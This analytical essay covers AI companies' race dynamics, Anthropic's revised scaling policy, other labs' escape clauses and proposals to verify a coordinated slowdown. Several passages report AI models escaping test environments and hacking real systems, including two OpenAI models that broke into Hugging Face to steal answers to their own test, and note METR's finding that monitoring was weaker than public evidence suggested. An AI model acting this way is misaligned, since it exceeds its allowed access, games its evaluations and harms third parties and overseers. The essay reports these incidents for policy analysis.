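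Some critics went further and argued that a promise that gives way to competition isn't a promise at all, which is too strong as a general principle. A country that agrees to disarm if its neighbour does has made a real promise, because the neighbour can bring the duty into force by disarming. Two of the situations in Anthropic's appendix work this way. But the 2023 promise mattered because it applied when rivals were gaining, which is when a company most wants to cut corners. A promise that lapses then can't reassure anybody about how the company will behave under pressure.

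It also can't do much to slow competitors. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a careful company could get its rivals to slow down by convincingly committing to move more slowly. Anthropic has told its rivals that it won't make that commitment alone. This could have made a difference only if they had believed its original promise, and Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

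Another critic objected to the word "cautious" itself, arguing that it describes what a company does in its circumstances, not a permanent quality of the company. On this view, people should stop calling a developer cautious if it drops its commitments in order to keep up with an incautious one that is moving as fast as it can.

This objection affects the whole minefield argument because Karnofsky defined cautious actors by their beliefs, as those who take misalignment very seriously. A company can keep believing that AI is extremely dangerous while behaving more and more like competitors that don't. But a cautious company protects the world by making its own AI less likely to cause a disaster, and this depends on its conduct.

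Still, a careful developer could give up some of its precautions and do more good than harm. In the earlier example where competition raised the rival's risk from 20% to 22%, the careful developer's own risk could rise from 10% to about 15% before its presence made things worse. But nobody knows the real numbers, and each small concession to competition looks acceptable on its own.

GovAI's two researchers disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought a company that reports that the danger is too high and then goes ahead will cause much less alarm than one that pauses. But they came to prefer the new policy to the realistic alternatives. If Anthropic had kept its promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have had a strong incentive to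 argue that it was adding little to the risk, even when this was false.

Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place, and they valued the new reports, especially those on models used only inside the company. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They argued that Anthropic should be campaigning harder for common rules, since it believes only such rules can solve the problem. Amodei's June and November 2026 proposals for federal legislation partly answer this criticism.

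### Escape clauses at other companies

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Several of them had already allowed for competition in their policies. OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 so that it could relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

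In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic moved to a similar position a year later, but listed some safeguards it would keep regardless.

Meta's definition of danger includes a comparison with rivals. Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, a model reaches the most serious levels of risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If people could do the same harm with a rival's model, Meta's would not reach those levels, so the rule would not apply and the company would not need an escape clause.

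OpenAI's 2025 clause is the most demanding of these, because it takes effect only after a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards when a rival was about to pass a threshold. That requires a forecast, and companies tend to overestimate how close their rivals are. But OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the careless developer doesn't set a high standard. If that developer has almost no safeguards, every other company could reduce its own to just above that level and still satisfy the rule.

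### What outsiders can see

The minefield argument treats companies differently according to how careful they are, so someone has to be able to judge how careful each one is. Policies help a little by showing what a company has said it will do, but Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's arrangement as "grading its own homework". Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties with its staff.

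METR has since tested how much an expert outsider can learn. In October 2026 it published a review of the part of Anthropic's Risk Report that deals with misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from such AI was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause it, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing material that Anthropic had removed from the public version, METR thought the company monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

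If METR is right, the low risk in July 2026 shows very little about how careful Anthropic is. A careless company with equally limited models would have been about as safe. The protection that comes from the models' limits will also weaken as they improve, unless better safeguards replace it. Readers without METR's access would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. But Anthropic gave a critical reviewer this access, and METR published its criticisms, so outsiders can learn more about Anthropic than about a company that allows no such review.

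Accidents don't show very well which companies are careful, either. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that over the summer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems. OpenAI has published a series of cases in which its agents misbehaved. A long list of such cases could mean that a company is careless, or that it looks hard for problems and admits to them, since a company that never looked would have none to publish.

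OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause its own training because one of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Companies can evidently sometimes pause despite competition. But this pause came after the damage, whereas the scaling policies were supposed to make companies stop before it.

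Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted training to stop. Insiders at the two companies described a similar problem, though the report doesn't show that Anthropic's caution makes no difference. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

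Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analysed. This could let the public compare the company's account with its employees' fears. However, Anthropic decides when a model meets that description, and the 30 days start only then.

Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced a delay, but news accounts differ about what Anthropic was delaying. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new models. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused some releases until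 it could improve its filters against misuse, and had also limited its staff's use of a model while it strengthened its monitoring. The simplest explanation is that the company delayed several things at about the same time.

Neither Nolan nor Johnson reports that the scaling policy required any of this. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and Amodei said the decision was not a response to an accident. The delay supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. An outsider can't easily check the quality of their work, but a company that wanted only to look careful would be unlikely to reassign so many of the people who build its products.

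The cost of the delay is harder to judge. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares rose about 7% after the delay was announced. Investors may reward responsible behaviour, as Amodei's idea of a race to the top would suggest, or they may have thought six weeks too short to matter. After the February rewrite, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks hardly meets that description, though Amodei said the company might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

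People who know Anthropic well still disagree about it. According to Nolan, several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. Anthropic has given METR and other outside evaluators access to its models much like an employee's, so they should be able to judge its conduct better than the public can.

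Anthropic's promises about using AI to build better AI follow the same pattern as its scaling policy. Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a shorter wait of 14 days.

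## Whether developers are trapped in the race or want to run it

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected other companies to carry on. Whether a deal could stop them depends on why they would carry on. Some may be hurrying only because their rivals are, and would be willing to slow down if everybody did. Others may want to win, and would welcome a rival's pause.

Both companies in Karnofsky's 2022 example are reluctant racers: Company A and Company B would each love to go slowly and hurry only because they fear each other. Their preferences differ from those in a true prisoner's dilemma, though people often call the situation one. The table ranks the outcomes for three imaginary companies from 3 (most preferred) to 0 (least preferred).

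| Outcome | Company in a prisoner's dilemma | Reluctant company, like Company A | Company that wants to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies go slowly | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| It races, the other goes slowly | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| It goes slowly, the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing, whatever the other company does. If both race, each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 2 each would get if both slowed down. Both would sign an enforceable agreement to slow down, but each would cheat if it could.

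Company A is easier to deal with. If it wants to go slowly, it prefers to do so whenever its rival does, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt, and only needs good reason to believe that its rival will. The company that wants to race is much harder to deal with, because it would rather both companies race than both slow down. It would refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement unless somebody compelled it, paid it or changed its mind.

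All three companies race when they expect their rivals to, so racing is only weak evidence of which kind a company is. Its response to a rule that would bind everybody is better evidence.

### Karnofsky's tigers

By July 2025 Karnofsky attributed most of what was happening to companies that want to race. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he told Wiblin that too many people in AI do not want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks. Others, he suspected, would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in return for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. He thought these people would be delighted if Anthropic announced that it was slowing down, because they would have a better chance of winning and would find it easier to recruit people who wanted to work at the frontier.

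He also considered what would happen if everyone who shares his fears stopped working on AI capabilities. He expected progress to slow only slightly, mainly because fewer talented people would be doing the work. The remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, but thought such a withdrawal would be bad overall.

Karnofsky was partly defending the ethics of working at an AI company. People shouldn't litter, even though one wrapper does little harm, because the world would be better if everyone who thinks like them refrained. He accepts that reasoning when people's choices are linked, but he sees little connection between his own decision to leave the race and anyone else's. He compared the situation to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which doesn't betray a partner in a prisoner's dilemma.

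Wiblin suggested that the older picture might once have been accurate. In 2019 the leading companies were OpenAI and DeepMind, followed by Anthropic in 2021, and their leaders were all fairly worried about AI. Karnofsky partly agreed, saying that a withdrawal ten years earlier would have slowed AI more, but that people would have done little with the extra time. That was a partial concession to Hoffman, whose complaint about OpenAI dates from that period.

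Wiblin also wondered whether some leaders were privately more worried than they admitted. Karnofsky doubted it. He said that he constantly tells people how terrifying he finds the situation, and that it seems to have little effect. He would be embarrassed if everyone secretly wished to slow down, he said, and astonished if that were true of Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta or the people developing AI in China.

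Karnofsky did not fully answer Wiblin's question about whether the remaining companies would take fewer risks if they had one fewer competitor. He talked mostly about lost talent. But even a company that badly wants to win can be more careful when its nearest rival is a year behind rather than a week. In *Racing to the precipice*, every team wants to win, and the danger still depends on how close the race is. Karnofsky could therefore be right about his rivals' motives and still underestimate how much Anthropic hurries them.

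In February 2026 he repeated the main point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his defence of Anthropic's rewritten policy. He wrote that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a unilateral pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He declined to name them and acknowledged that this could change. He also wrote that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

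### The case for winning

Some people argue for racing because they fear who would win if they didn't. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might make a decade's progress in algorithms within a year. He expected the resulting superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and thought it must not go to an authoritarian government.

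This is the competition frame that Karnofsky described in 2021, but Aschenbrenner also gave a safety argument for it. He argued that if two countries are level, neither can spare any time for alignment, whereas a country two years ahead can spend some of its lead on it. His hope that the democracies would lead closely resembles Karnofsky's hope of containment, with countries in place of companies.

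Aschenbrenner thought an early treaty was unrealistic. In his view, nuclear arms control worked reasonably well because each side already had so many weapons that a little cheating would not change the balance, but a country that secretly broke an AI agreement might gain an overwhelming advantage within months. He thought China would accept a deal only once it saw that it would lose, and that the United States should then offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI.

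American policy uses similar language. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the Race", declares that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", as quoted in Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The plan makes 103 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. In January 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was still presenting the plan to Congress as the administration's strategy, in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*.

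David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", argued in June against a regulator that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If each approval took several months, a few of them could use up the whole lead.

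His estimate fits Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. But Sacks assumes that China would keep its pace while America slowed, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) disputes. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation, and may steal American algorithms, so they would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly.

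Suppose, as an invented example, that China is eight months behind and the United States slows down enough to lose four months of progress. If China is unaffected, the American lead falls to four months. If half of China's progress depends on America's, China loses two months as well, and the lead falls only to six. In that case, four months of caution would shorten the American lead by two months.

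Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman answered the broader argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argued that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, its rivals would have a strong motive to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeded. Racing would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI, and the winning project would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home. They concluded that the assumptions behind the race also make it self-defeating, and that each country would prefer to cooperate if it could trust the other to do the same.

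Several developments would weaken Aschenbrenner's case. He expected the rapid growth in computing power and spending to end around 2030, so if AI still couldn't do research by then, there would be less reason to hurry. His doubts about treaties would look weaker if China accepted intrusive inspections before it was clearly losing. His safety argument also assumes the leader would spend its lead on safety, so a government that kept racing with a two-year lead would undermine it. Sacks's argument depends on the size of the gap, and a lead of two or three years would make a month's delay matter much less.

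### The case that the ground is not mined

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that being first matters so much or that one company's mistake could kill everybody. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies take decades to change the world because businesses have to reorganise around them and people are slow to trust them with anything dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They think a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would usually fail at small tasks before anybody gave it an important one.

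In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take seriously the worry that reckless companies will drive out careful ones, but think the outcome depends on who pays for accidents. Makers of self-driving cars pay for their own. Uber and Cruise both gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. Social media companies pay for little of the harm that their recommendations do, so competition made them less careful, and governments have more reason to step in. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis excludes military AI, but much of Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for racing rests on military uses.

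If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a careful company at the front of the race does little to protect the rest of the world. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose keeping advanced AI in a few trusted hands, because a single failure there would be more serious.

Both sides can cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Resilience worked in this case, but the accident happened during a test, before any customer or regulator had decided whether to trust the models,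 so the checks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on did not yet apply.

AI's growing use in building AI is a harder problem for them. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May. They also described an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing power, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer well to full-scale models. An AI company can use its own model to build the next one as soon as that model works, without waiting for outsiders to change their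 practices.

Favaro and Clark also described limits like those Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became the bottleneck. Favaro and Clark wrote that no amount of intelligence can show in a weekend what a drug does over decades, or hold elections sooner than a constitution allows. Progress could therefore be extremely fast inside a laboratory and much slower outside it. That would leave institutions less prepared for a dangerous system, even if most people had noticed little change in their own lives.

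In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor made a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes AI taking over AI research extremely quickly. They agreed that AI able to match people at nearly all intellectual work would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes does not meet that condition, because people still choose most of the problems. If AI also chose the problems, and businesses quickly handed over whole jobs to it, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

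### Offers to slow down together

According to Axios, Anthropic was the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In the June report, Favaro and Clark wrote that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that a slowdown that only let the least cautious catch up could leave everybody less safe. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if reliable systems existed for checking compliance and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

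They acknowledged that one company could pause immediately, but said this "would change who the front-runner is" without getting governments and companies to decide anything together. The reluctant company in the table would reason the same way, and Karnofsky, who commented on a draft, had said something similar in February. It is still a prediction about what Anthropic would do in circumstances that do not yet exist.

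OpenAI joined the call for an international watchdog that month, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

On 28 July employees of several competing companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated research might make AI improve faster than people could understand or control, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not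 a pause itself.

The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Anthropic employees accounted for 533, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. By 2 August the list had 1,324 signatories, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). They included Amodei, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI work.

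According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped write the statement.

In 2025 Karnofsky guessed that little would change if everyone said what they really thought. A year later, more than a thousand people at competing companies publicly supported preparing for a slowdown, which is some evidence against his account of the race. One of them, Jeff Klingner of Google, wrote that this might matter because coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies see that the others also think they need to slow down. Carlsmith makes the same argument with his stag hunt.

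The evidence is weaker for the people Karnofsky named. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. Zhao's signature doesn't commit Zuckerberg. Even at the companies that endorsed the statement, only a small minority of employees signed it. One count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Senior researchers were more likely to sign, so these figures may understate support among the people who build the models.

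Signing also required little commitment, since a company that wanted to race could support research on tools that it hoped nobody would use. The signatories disagreed about when to use the tools. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Dylan Moore, also at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while its competitors continued.

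### The charge of self-interest

Critics accused Anthropic of making its June proposal to look responsible before selling shares to the public, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*. The company went public five months later. A joint slowdown could also suit the companies already in front, because newcomers would find it harder to catch up under rules written around the leaders' existing models.

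The timing does not show that the proposal was insincere. Anthropic's executives had worried publicly about racing for years, and a real pause would be expensive for a company that had just promised investors rapid growth. Axios reported that about 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI. Karnofsky's old question is whether a wish for commercial success could explain a company's choice. Praising a future pause can be good publicity, but that wish would not easily explain accepting a binding rule that stopped the company's own next model.

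Other critics thought the July statement too weak. Nate Soares, who had called for a worldwide halt, objected to its opening, which says only that a good outcome from AI "is not guaranteed". If engineers disagreed about a bridge as much as experts disagree about whether AI will destroy civilisation, he wrote, somebody would close the bridge at once. He wanted the signatories to say that society might need to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought that many people would not have signed a statement containing the word "stop". If he is right, the number of signatures is much better evidence of support for preparing to slow down than of support for slowing down.

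The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the July statement's reasoning. It saw good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but found it much less certain how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It still thought some preparation was justified.

### Washington and Beijing

The US government has not settled on one position. On 2 June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary arrangement for companies to share certain advanced models with the government. Officials then restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, with few published rules, as Nolan described. So an administration that talked of winning the race was willing to hold back American companies when a model alarmed it. But the restrictions covered who could use finished models and did not limit how fast companies could build better ones.

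Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, backed the July statement and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). On 3 September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves that independent experts could verify (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

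The companies went further that month. Amodei published his essay on pacing, and leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which experts discussed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House that provided for audits but did not limit how fast they could develop AI.

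China matters most to people who fear that a slowdown would give it the lead. The U.S. and Chinese governments had planned an AI dialogue for September, and Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to use it to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had also put AI at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. It cautioned against relying on the two leaders to slow AI down but did not rule out that they might.

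In October Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Aschenbrenner's view was nearly the opposite, that China would come to terms once it knew it was losing. If Salib is right, the lead that Washington wants to protect is an obstacle to a pacing agreement, and American negotiators would have to offer China a way to catch up or make refusal very damaging to it.

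Much also depends on what China's leaders want. Good inspections might be enough if they would rather go slowly as long as America does too, but if they want to race, inspections would only confirm it.

### What verification would still require

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that an agreement doesn't need trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side must then be confident that the other is also holding back. Favaro and Clark explained that this is harder for AI than for missiles because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and because the same chips have ordinary uses. Whoever kept going in secret might take the lead. An agreement would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

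They pointed out that governments had verified other arms agreements, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but had needed decades to build the methods and the trust. Researchers have started developing methods for AI. Mowshowitz cites work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, showing that a model's internal calculations can be repeated exactly if its developer reports enough detail. An inspector could use this to check whether a company's chips had done the work it declared, but the method would not reveal undeclared chips.

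Inspectors also need to know what to measure. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when AI above a certain level of capability is developed. Computing power is easier to monitor than capability, and a government could cap how much of it a company uses to train a model. But a cap on training alone would limit capability less over time, because better algorithms let a company build a more capable model with the same computing power.

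Limiting the total computing power a company uses, including for experiments, could do more. Favaro and Clark expect that if AI came to build its own successors, the pace of progress would depend on the available computing power and how quickly the AI found more efficient methods. But enforcing this limit would require inspectors to see nearly everything the company does with its chips.

Measuring capability directly means giving inspectors access to models before release. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced work into private systems that few people could examine. Outsiders would have to test those systems, and rivals would have to believe the results. In June there were reports that the administration had told CAISI, the government centre that tests frontier models, to stop publishing its findings.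 Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about these reports in *CAISI Letter* (2026). Secret findings may help American officials decide when to slow a company down, but they give Beijing no reason to believe that the company has slowed.
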